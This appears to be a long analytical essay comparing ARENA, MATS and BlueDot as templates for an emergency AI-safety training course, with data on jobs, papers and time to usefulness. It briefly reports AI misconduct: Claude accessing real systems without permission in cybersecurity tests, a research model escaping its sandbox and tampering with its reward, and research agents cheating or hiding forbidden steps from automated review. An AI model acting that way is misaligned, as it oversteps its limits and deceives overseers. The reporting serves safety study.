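# Alignment training programs as models for an emergency course: what ARENA, MATS and BlueDot show

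## The three programs and what an emergency course would add

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. This is difficult because developers create a large language model by training a neural network on a large amount of text and adjusting it with further training, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They have to find out by experiment what the finished model will do.

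BlueDot Impact, ARENA and MATS all prepare people for alignment research. BlueDot runs short online discussion courses. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a coding bootcamp in London. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, runs a research fellowship. All three work at the pace of ordinary career changes, whereas an emergency course would be written in advance and run at short notice to prepare many people for urgent safety work. As far as anyone has reported, no alignment program has ever run as an emergency course, so these three provide the closest evidence on how one might go.

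### What a newcomer has to learn

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course for engineers and researchers, covers the main areas of technical safety work. One is training for alignment, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Another is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The course also covers evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Two other areas are AI control, the search for safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its developers, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check.

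A good software engineer or physicist already brings programming, statistics and patience with broken experiments to alignment research. But they lack a working knowledge of which dangers the field takes seriously, what researchers have already tried and who is working on what, and without it they can take a month to rediscover a known result. They also lack some technical skills particular to the field, such as building a transformer (the network design behind today's language models), examining its internal activity, or writing software that gives a model hundreds of test questions and scores the answers.

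Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is harder to define. It is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, interpret results and know when to stop. Suppose a newcomer has the skill to write a test for deception, and the model passes. The newcomer still needs judgment to decide whether the model would behave the same way outside a test, and whether another week of work would settle the matter.

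Roughly speaking, BlueDot teaches context and ARENA teaches technical skills, while MATS is where people practise judgment under supervision.

### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit based in London, with a second office in San Francisco. It began in 2022, and its early courses were called AI Safety Fundamentals. Ang advertised one that had 20 places and took three hours a day for five days. BlueDot now has more than 10,000 alumni across all its subjects, which include governance and biosecurity. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours each, which participants complete in one intensive week or spread over several.

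The technical course runs for either six days at five hours a day or six weeks at five hours a week, with the same content. Each unit starts with two to three hours of reading and writing. About eight participants then discuss the material on a two-hour video call with a facilitator who knows the field. The entry requirement is modest, and BlueDot Impact offers a two-hour primer for people who do not meet it. Participants gain an overview of the research and some practice in arguing about it. Building comes later, in a separate 30-hour Project Sprint, where people who can already code attempt their own technical contribution with weekly mentoring.

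The Deep Field Fellowship, one of the full-time options listed in BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, comes closer to the pace of an emergency. It is held in person in San Francisco, and the next round runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027. Its slogan, "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks", is a promise to applicants and shouldn't be treated as evidence of how much they learn.

### ARENA

ARENA's second run lasted six weeks. O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on it, wanted participants to spend at least 240 hours thinking about alignment. The team built the material from a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, a bootcamp by the safety organisation Redwood Research, and feedback on the first run. The chapter on engineering very large training runs took four days. Participants rated it poorly, and the organisers decided to break it up. The second run had no chapter on evaluations,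 but a few years later they have their own week.

ARENA's present course takes five weeks. Its ninth run was scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places, at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on transformers and interpretability, on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and on evaluations with an introduction to AI control. In the last week they do a capstone project, usually replicating a published paper.

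On a typical day at ARENA, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work in pairs through set coding exercises. Teaching assistants are available throughout to help with the exercises. In the eighth run, in May and June 2026, participants could call for one on Slack. Several told ARENA that the teaching was among the best things about the course. Twenty-seven people started that run and 26 finished.

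Complete beginners would struggle at ARENA. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and they do about eight hours of preparatory work before they arrive. After the seventh run, ARENA wrote that it was "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Eight of the 26 people who finished the eighth run came from AI safety work or fellowships. ARENA's results therefore partly reflect the knowledge and experience participants already had. An emergency course would have to work for recruits who are capable engineers or scientists but new to AI safety.

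### MATS

Ryan Kidd, who took part in the MATS pilot and went on to help run the program, recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot had five participants. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 63 in the fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24. The summer 2026 cohort, with 120 fellows, was the largest up to then, according to the copy of MATS's announcement on Longterm Wiki.

That summer program ran for 12 weeks. MATS then scheduled its first autumn cohort for 10 weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. The winter 2027 cohort goes back to 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April. The autumn cohort is probably shorter because the calendar is crowded, and its length doesn't show that ten weeks are enough.

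A MATS fellow spends the early weeks working out an independent project with a mentor, an experienced researcher who guides the project and judges its results. MATS has no sequence of set exercises like ARENA's. It asks for two milestones. The first has in the past been a project proposal or research plan, and the second is a poster at a symposium. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages.

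Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan, report and keep to schedule but is not the scientific authority on the project. In an older post, MATS explained that it had introduced separate support staff because fellows have problems they would not take to their mentor, which someone who does not evaluate them can help solve.

After the main phase, fellows who show strong potential can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research, which typically starts about two weeks later, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*. About three-quarters of fellows continue. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. For every 100 fellows, the 12-week main phase comes to 1,200 person-weeks. If 75 of them stay for another 26 weeks, that adds 1,950 person-weeks,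 or 62% of the total. If those 75 stayed for a year, the share would be about 76%.

The label "a 12-week program" is misleading because people training to be researchers at MATS do most of their research after week 12. Anyone who credits the alumni's papers to 12 weeks of training will badly underestimate how long they took. MATS has since added a Residency for foundational questions that "take years, not weeks, to pay off", with a two-year path for staff researchers.

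### From one program to the next

BlueDot Impact presents its technical course as preparation for fellowships, and names ARENA and MATS among them. ARENA lists MATS first among the places its alumni have gone, a route O'Rourke and McDougall were already hoping for after ARENA's second run. Taking all three programs would require 30 hours, then five weeks, then 12 weeks, or about 18 weeks of full-time work before any extension. It would take a good deal longer on the calendar because each program has its own application round. People can take the programs in a different order, since MATS accepts people without machine learning experience and ARENA accepts people who have already finished a fellowship elsewhere.

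All three programs are designed to start careers. BlueDot Impact invites visitors to "Build a career in AI safety, fast". One of ARENA's four stated goals is to speed up participants' move into the field, and participants split the final week between the capstone and career planning. MATS describes its task as training "the next generation of AI safety researchers and founders".

MATS fellows have produced more than 215 publications, by the program's own count. But fellows and their mentors choose the research questions together and refine them as they work, and usually nobody outside needs the answer by a particular date. So it makes sense that MATS reports where its alumni work, with 75% of those from before 2026 in alignment, transparency or security. This figure doesn't measure the program's counterfactual effect, which depends on what participants would have done without it.

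### What changes in an emergency

Suppose an AI developer finds signs of dangerous behaviour in a new model and has six weeks to examine it. There are far more tests to run than its safety staff can manage, and several hundred able engineers offer to help.

In an emergency, the deadline is fixed. A MATS fellow who starts slowly may still do good work in the extension, but a recruit who needs 12 weeks to become productive contributes nothing to a six-week emergency, even if they go on to have a good career. The important measure is therefore time to usefulness, which is the time from a recruit's first day until their work is worth more than the experienced staff time it uses. None of the programs set out to measure this. ARENA's surveys record how competent participants feel, and MATS counts papers and jobs.

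The recruits also arrive all at once. ARENA teaches about 30 people at a time and MATS's largest summer cohort had 120. BlueDot has taught thousands, but in groups of about eight, each with its own facilitator.

The mentors are also busy. MATS draws them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and similar places, whose staff would be needed first in an emergency. An hour with a fellow normally takes an hour from a mentor's own research, and in an emergency it would take that hour from the work the recruits came to speed up.

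Software managers know a version of this problem as Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks stated it in 1975, after managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. He had added programmers when the project fell behind schedule, and later concluded that this delayed it further. He called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", but the two causes behind it are real.

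New people have to learn the project before they can contribute, and the people who teach them are the ones who were doing the work, so output falls before it rises. The number of possible conversations also grows faster than the staff. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so ten people make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, about 27 times as many.

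Planning can weaken both causes. If fifty people each run a separate test and send the result to one place, they do not need 1,225 conversations, so it helps to choose the recruits' jobs with care. Training takes less away from the project's work if someone wrote the lessons before the emergency began, or if the teachers are people the project can spare.

Some of the teaching can be done from written material. ARENA publishes its exercises on a public website, and TARA, a program in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches the same curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks to people who keep their jobs or studies. But TARA still recruits its own teaching assistants. One participant in ARENA's eighth run told ARENA that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than any speedup over studying alone. A MATS mentor's help is even harder to put in a textbook, since most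 of it concerns one fellow's project and whatever went wrong with it that week. Which parts of these programs can someone write down in advance, and which need an experienced person's time?

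## Choosing the jobs the course prepares people for

How much of the teaching can be written in advance depends on the job the recruit will do afterwards. The title "safety researcher" covers both a person who runs a finished test on a new model and a person who decides what a team will study for the next two years. Those jobs need different kinds and lengths of training, so the designers of a course that has to work within weeks must first choose which jobs to prepare people for.

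### Six jobs, from running a test to setting a direction

Technical safety work divides usefully into six jobs, ordered roughly by how much research judgment they take. The order is an inference, and no program has measured how long people need to get from one job to the next.

| Job | What it takes | Supervision | Sign that the person is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing evaluation | Python, care with settings, the habit of reading transcripts as well as scores | Someone on call who knows the software | They rerun a test with a known result and get that result, and they notice faults that staff planted |
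| Building a new evaluation | Turning a worry into behaviour that a program can score | An experienced researcher reviews the design, then the first results | The test separates a model known to misbehave from one that doesn't, and a colleague can repeat it |
| Reproducing a result | Reading papers closely, training or examining models, debugging | A few hours of help, since the published result serves as an answer key | They match the result or show which step fails |
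| Engineering on someone else's project | Working quickly in a large, unfamiliar codebase | The project lead sets tasks and reviews the code | The lead accepts the work with few corrections and hands over another task |
| Leading a project | Choosing experiments, interpreting them, stopping in time | Regular meetings with a mentor | Experts on the question accept the answer |
| Setting a research direction | A considered view of which dangers matter and what evidence would bear on them | Criticism from peers | Other researchers take up the direction, over months or years |

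Mistakes in running even an existing evaluation can do real damage. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported three incidents in which Claude had got into real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error in a third party's test environment had left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices the company now asks outside testers to follow. Before each evaluation they should verify that the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model works) has no internet access. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't finish a task as intended often looks for another way to do it.

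The prompt should also state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". In the July tests, the prompt falsely told Claude that it had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. These rules fit on a page or two, and an engineer who has never read an alignment paper could follow all of them. Of the six jobs, this one is best suited to a course written in advance.

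Building an evaluation is harder to teach because a new test has no known answer to check it against. The course could get round this by keeping a model with a known fault. Anthropic trained one on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn its reward by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function, while none of the company's production models misbehaved to the same degree. A recruit's new test for this kind of recklessness should distinguish that model from the production models. Anthropic made the model for research, and using one like it to grade recruits is only a suggestion. The course team would have to prepare such models before the emergency.

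People don't have to take the jobs in order. A senior engineer might start on someone else's project and never design an evaluation, and a physicist who has led projects for years may have good judgment but struggle with the code.

### What hiring organisations have asked for

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people in the field, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Jones et al., 2024) sorts the people these organisations wanted into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and open up new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough of the science to follow it but are most useful as managers and communicators who make other researchers more productive.

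Safety teams at the large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators to clear it. Organisations of 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers most, because their founders could no longer manage everyone. Few wanted connectors. In the comments under the study, a co-author recalled that many interviewees made requests like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors".

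A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair if the study is used as a guide to the field's long-term needs, but it matters less for an emergency course, whose recruits would join teams that already have a direction. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team complained that the study understated the importance of research engineers. They wrote that one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without people who could solve very hard engineering problems.

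The study also compared how easily organisations could find each type outside the field. They often hired amplifiers with little experience of AI safety. Iterators from outside could need six months or more of extra training, and outside connectors were close to impossible to hire. The six-month figure came from employers filling permanent posts, so it reflects a higher standard than an emergency would require.

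MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews and wrote the report, calls the result a synthesis of impressions. The main complaint was that organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. They still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work.

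According to these interviews, AI companies separate safety research from putting its results into production, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. They fill the production jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Interviewees also said that three-month fellowships are often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. A course lasting a few weeks therefore has no reliable way to certify project leaders.

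Demand for managers has kept growing. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asks in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) for experienced managers who can oversee AI-generated work and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. Kidd, on Into AI Safety, called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of building up the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post largely about communications, operations and management jobs, estimates that mid-career professionals need perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. That is one person's guess, and a commenter was "pretty skeptical". Even so, an emergency course should reserve some places for people who have run technical teams elsewhere, because if it took only engineers, the mentors would have to manage them.

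### What AI agents can already do

Since those interviews, AI agents have taken on much of the work in the first four rows of the table. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code and take many steps without help.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair small language models. They chose ten familiar faults, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and send it to a separate program for scoring. Then it would start again, having seen what the other agents had tried.

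Each fault had between three and five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If even one benchmark stayed at its starting point, the mean was zero, so an agent couldn't win by excelling on a single test. The scoring program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

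For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%.

The test favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result of their second experiment is harder to dismiss. Thirty new runs that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

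The agents were also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent and $150 an hour for each researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the computers used to train the models, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also reported that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

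Agents did much worse when nobody had defined success for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model fees and further credit for computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

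The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those of the original authors. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

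Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the work. But the faults Kirgis and colleagues describe are mostly failures of research judgment, which newcomers also lack.

### Whether recruits still matter

These results may mean that recruits matter less than they used to. If agents can run tests, reproduce results and write code, an experienced researcher may get more from an hour directing agents than from an hour teaching a person. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and the change may come sooner. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the research nonprofit METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice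 as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

The other reading is that people's work moves to specifying the tasks and checking the results. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. The benchmarks matter because when the agents worked towards only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

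There is also plenty to check. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, or about 38, because they had detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, while others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated review. An engineer who is good at statistics could learn to spot the resubmissions in an afternoon. By the spring of 2026, faults in Anthropic's training environments were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and a person had to rule on every environment that the automated review flagged.

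But not everyone can be relied on to check well. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The interviewees in late 2025 reported that senior engineers notice when an agent has designed a program badly, while junior ones often accept the code without questioning it. An emergency course would recruit capable engineers, and their experience with other software may well carry over to checking, but nobody has measured this.

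An emergency may also cast doubt on the agents, since the model under suspicion could be the one meant to do the work. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. An emergency response that relied entirely on agents could stall.

For these reasons, the second reading, in which recruits move towards writing specifications and checking results, looks stronger for now. That could change soon. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If agents begin to satisfy the original authors, people will have less reason to lead routine projects themselves.

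### Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers

Anthropic has already moved a large group of engineers at short notice. In early April 2026 its security team directed the whole company to prioritise hardening its defences over other work, even research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

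Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. Anthropic lists these as results of the whole effort, so it isn't clear which of them the 150 engineers produced. It has published nothing about how it prepared the engineers or how much time its security specialists spent supervising them.

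Product engineers already deal with access rights and unreliable services, and these engineers also knew the company's code. The case shows that a company can redirect about 150 people to urgent work close to their skills and have most teams finish within a few months. The work was not alignment research, so we can't estimate from this case how long the same people would need to design a good test for deception.

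Another Anthropic project that April was closer to alignment work. The company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and asked staff to test and repair the ones they had built. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. These checks directly affected how models behave, and the people who did them already knew the code.

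A later reassignment does include alignment. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed new laws for advanced AI and described voluntary steps his company was taking, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the second group as engineers joining the safety team. Neither article gives the number going into alignment or explains how the company will train them.

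Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks while this work goes on. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, so it isn't an emergency, but the scale and timetable are close to what an emergency course would face. If Anthropic recorded when each person's work began to outweigh the help they received, it would have the first direct measurement of time to usefulness from a move of this kind.

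### Which jobs to pick

How quickly a failure shows is a good basis for choosing jobs. If a recruit reruns a known evaluation and gets the wrong answer, a teaching assistant can see it the same day and either help or find that person other work. But a mentor may not know for a month that a recruit is leading a project badly, and by then the emergency could be over.

Most recruits should therefore train first to run existing evaluations and check the work of agents. Those who do well could go on to build new evaluations, with an experienced researcher approving each design. Reproducing a published result is a good exercise, but it should be a job only when the response depends on that result. Engineering on existing projects suits recruits from inside the affected company, who can skip the weeks an outsider would spend learning the code. The course should leave leading projects and setting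 research direction to people who already do that work, and use its few management places to train managers who can free some of those people's time.

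## Estimating how long recruits take to become useful

The designers of an emergency course also need to know roughly how long each of the six jobs takes to learn. ARENA, BlueDot and MATS publish a good deal about what became of their participants, but most of it doesn't show how long they took to learn a job.

### Finishing, getting a job, publishing and being relied on

Suppose a physicist starts a five-week course in January and finishes it in February. She gets a job with a safety organisation in June and submits her first paper in October. Her team begins to rely on her some time between June and October, perhaps in August. By then she has taken over a set of tests from a senior colleague, who no longer checks every result.

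Only the August date comes close to marking when she became useful. The course timetable set the February date, the June date depended on who was hiring, and the October date probably depended more on a conference deadline than on her progress.

Programs mostly report completion, jobs and papers because they can count them from attendance lists, online profiles and publication records. To learn when a team began to rely on a newcomer, a program would have to ask the team's lead repeatedly, over months, how much help the newcomer needed and what they contributed.

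Completion rates are the least informative measure of how quickly recruits become useful. Almost everyone finished ARENA's eighth run, and MATS reports that nobody dropped out of its spring 2024 extension. When nearly everyone finishes, we can't use completion to identify who became useful quickly.

### How many people found jobs

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is the most informative employment study because it records what people were doing both before and after the course. It covers the 342 people to whom BlueDot offered places in 2022. Judging by their applications, 18 of them already worked on AI safety. In January 2024 BlueDot surveyed its alumni and searched for each person online, and counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105 in about two years.

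BlueDot gives the 123 as 37% of 342, but it is 36%. The larger problem is that 342 is the number of offers. Nobody knows how many people took the course, because in 2022 the staff often had no record of who came to the sessions. The share among those who completed it is probably higher.

Of the 105, 85 said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course. On these figures, the course redirected 5.8% of the people offered a place into AI safety and sped up the careers of another 24.9%.

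Both numbers are rough. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between BlueDot's two counts, and made many people think harder about AI, so some of the 20 might have changed careers without the course. But some of the 85 might have failed to enter the field without it, in which case "sped up" understates the course's effect. BlueDot also doesn't say by how many weeks or months it sped anyone up, which is the figure planners of an emergency course would need.

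BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. This can't be compared directly with the 2022 result, though it looks much faster, because the newer figure counts graduates instead of offers, covers governance and biosecurity as well as alignment, and comes without a definition of an impactful role. Even if people do find work faster now, there are many more jobs than in 2022, which could explain the change without any improvement in the training.

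ARENA asks its participants about jobs on the last day of the course. Its reports on three runs give these results:

| ARENA run | Participants | Full-time safety work confirmed | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, September–October 2024 | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 8, most of them arranged before the course | 19 |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes | 24 |

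According to ARENA, most of the eight in the fifth run already had their offers when they arrived, often for research posts or doctoral places, and took the course to do those jobs better. The fifth run may therefore not be the best result, although it looks like it. A reader of the report on the fourth run reasonably asked ARENA how four people had got through full hiring processes in about four weeks, and what would have happened without the course. The report doesn't settle this.

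In ARENA's seventh run, one of the four people in hiring processes said the opportunity came directly from attending. The report's summary gives the number applying or planning to apply as 24, but the figures in the body add up to 25.

The number of participants with jobs on the last day of a five-week course mainly reflects who had one before it started, so it doesn't establish that ARENA's teaching got worse between the fifth run and the seventh. Participants in the seventh run rated their own skills more highly at the end, and ARENA described the job market as highly competitive. None of the three reports includes data on participants after the last day.

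In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered (46% of the alumni), 78% were doing alignment work, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing research independently. Independent researchers may do excellent work, but there is usually no team waiting to use it.

The 46% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. It implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked in alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't respond worked in the field, and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field also have less reason to answer questions about it.

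Later counts make the low end of that range unlikely. MATS said in 2024 that it was tracing where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information. In a 2026 announcement, it said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. It had given about the same figure for all alumni when it advertised the summer 2026 program. The 75% on its website also includes the 2025 alumni, some of whom may still have been looking for work, and MATS describes the category slightly differently there.

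In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a partial outside check, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that roughly 80% still worked in AI safety. He produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as AI safety work, and treats it as rough. His data covers only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who regret it or have moved on are more likely to leave it out. Seventy-two of the 647 (11%) had gone on to another fellowship, so some of those counted as working in AI safety may still have been in training.

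Together, these figures show that most people who complete a selective fellowship stay in the field, but they don't show how many weeks anyone needed to become useful.

### Why job figures are a poor guide to training time

Many participants had already decided to change career. People in ARENA's seventh run rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at an average of 8.3 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 after it. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this determined would often have found another way into the field.

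The participants were also unusually able. ARENA received about 370 applications for the 30 places in its seventh run. Ten of the 33 participants in its fourth run had worked as software engineers at top companies for more than four years. An engineer admitted to ARENA might have got a safety job that year anyway. The fairest test would compare the people admitted with applicants who narrowly missed out, but none of these reports includes that comparison.

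Participants' prior commitment and selective admissions make the programs' effect look larger than it was. Hiring delays make it look smaller, because people who are ready but waiting to be hired appear unready.

MATS followed up with the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension about five months after they finished, and 18 replied. Eleven of them (61%) worked full-time on AI safety, and three had no paid position. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan who had done so by then.

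MATS blames the unemployment partly on a shortage of positions, and partly on weak backup plans and gaps in some people's technical skills. Participants worried that the top companies were asking for three to five years of engineering experience. An emergency course would avoid most of the wait for a job, because recruits would have work as soon as they could do it. The skill gaps would remain, though, and we can't tell from the employment figures how much of the delay each cause explains.

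### How long a first paper takes

A paper is better evidence of usefulness than a job, because whoever wrote it has at least finished a piece of research. Participants in the MATS extension told MATS that the ten-week main program had only got their research moving and had left them far from publishable results. By the end of the four-month extension, about 26 weeks after the main program began, about 75% had published something, such as a paper, a forum post or a codebase.

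MATS selected the group of 36 from 50 cohort members who applied for the extension, based on mentors' endorsements, independent funding and a review of their research plans. The report is also inconsistent about how many of them had work accepted at conferences. It gives the share as 57% of the published work in one place and 57% of the whole group in another, which means either 15 people or 21.

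A second MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, shows a similar pattern. In the two newest groups, 12 of 33 respondents (36%) had a publication since the program, compared with 22 of 30 (73%) in the two groups before them. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that it attracted the more successful alumni. That bias should affect old and new groups alike, so the gap most likely reflects how long papers take to appear.

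The 2024 survey is the only source in which alumni estimated how much time MATS saved them. Ten percent said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another question found that for 78%, the publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Sixty-eight percent of alumni had published something, most often a post on LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment work first appears. The answers about what would have happened without MATS are guesses by people who enjoyed the program.

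Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its researchers mentor outsiders. It planned the first round for 10 to 15 people over six months from March 2025, and aimed for each to be first or joint first author of a paper. More than 80% of the fellows produced a paper, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Over 40% joined the company full-time, according to a copy of a later Anthropic advertisement.

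The program now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people. By autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that over 65% had published and over 35% had joined the company. The fall may mean that four months is too short for some people, that the larger intake is weaker, or that the newest fellows haven't had time to publish. Mentors also pitch projects to the fellows, which gives them a head start over people who have to find their own question.

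LASR Labs in London is faster still. It says participants spend one week choosing among projects and then 12 weeks writing and submitting a paper, in teams of three or four with an experienced supervisor. It reports that four of its five teams in 2023 had papers accepted, either at the ICLR conference or at workshops (smaller meetings attached to a big conference). It also reports that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024, and that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 round.

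A LASR team of three or four people working for 13 weeks spends 39 to 52 person-weeks on each paper, more than a single MATS fellow spends in 26 weeks. LASR's participants may not be learning any faster than MATS's, but they finish sooner because they share the work, and finishing sooner is what matters in an emergency. Each team also needs only one supervisor. LASR says that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but doesn't explain how it counted.

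For most emergency work, though, the time recruits take to produce a paper overestimates how long they take to become useful. A team checking whether a model deceives its users needs an answer and some reason to trust it, but doesn't need a related-work section or weeks of polishing.

### An engineer who was useful before he was hired

The fullest account of someone changing fields is Jay Bailey's, in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* and its sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. Bailey, an Australian software engineer, had three and a half years of experience, some of it at Amazon, and had done almost no machine learning. A grant paid him to study for about five months. He studied around 20 hours a week, for a total of roughly 430 hours, or 11 full-time weeks.

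In that time he learned some calculus, probability and linear algebra, reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a transformer and won a place at MATS. Some of those hours fell in the early part of MATS. He had assumed he would need a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, the standard neural network library, but later decided that this was far from true.

Two newcomers to MATS produced and wrote up an interesting result within a day or two, but it would not appear in any count of papers or jobs. While waiting in Berkeley for the projects to be ready, Bailey and another participant tested whether GPT-3 became better at deceiving when it wrote out its reasoning first, and found that it did. Their mentor asked them not to publish the result, for fear of helping people build more capable models. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, later showed an improved version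 of the idea at the UK government's AI Safety Summit.

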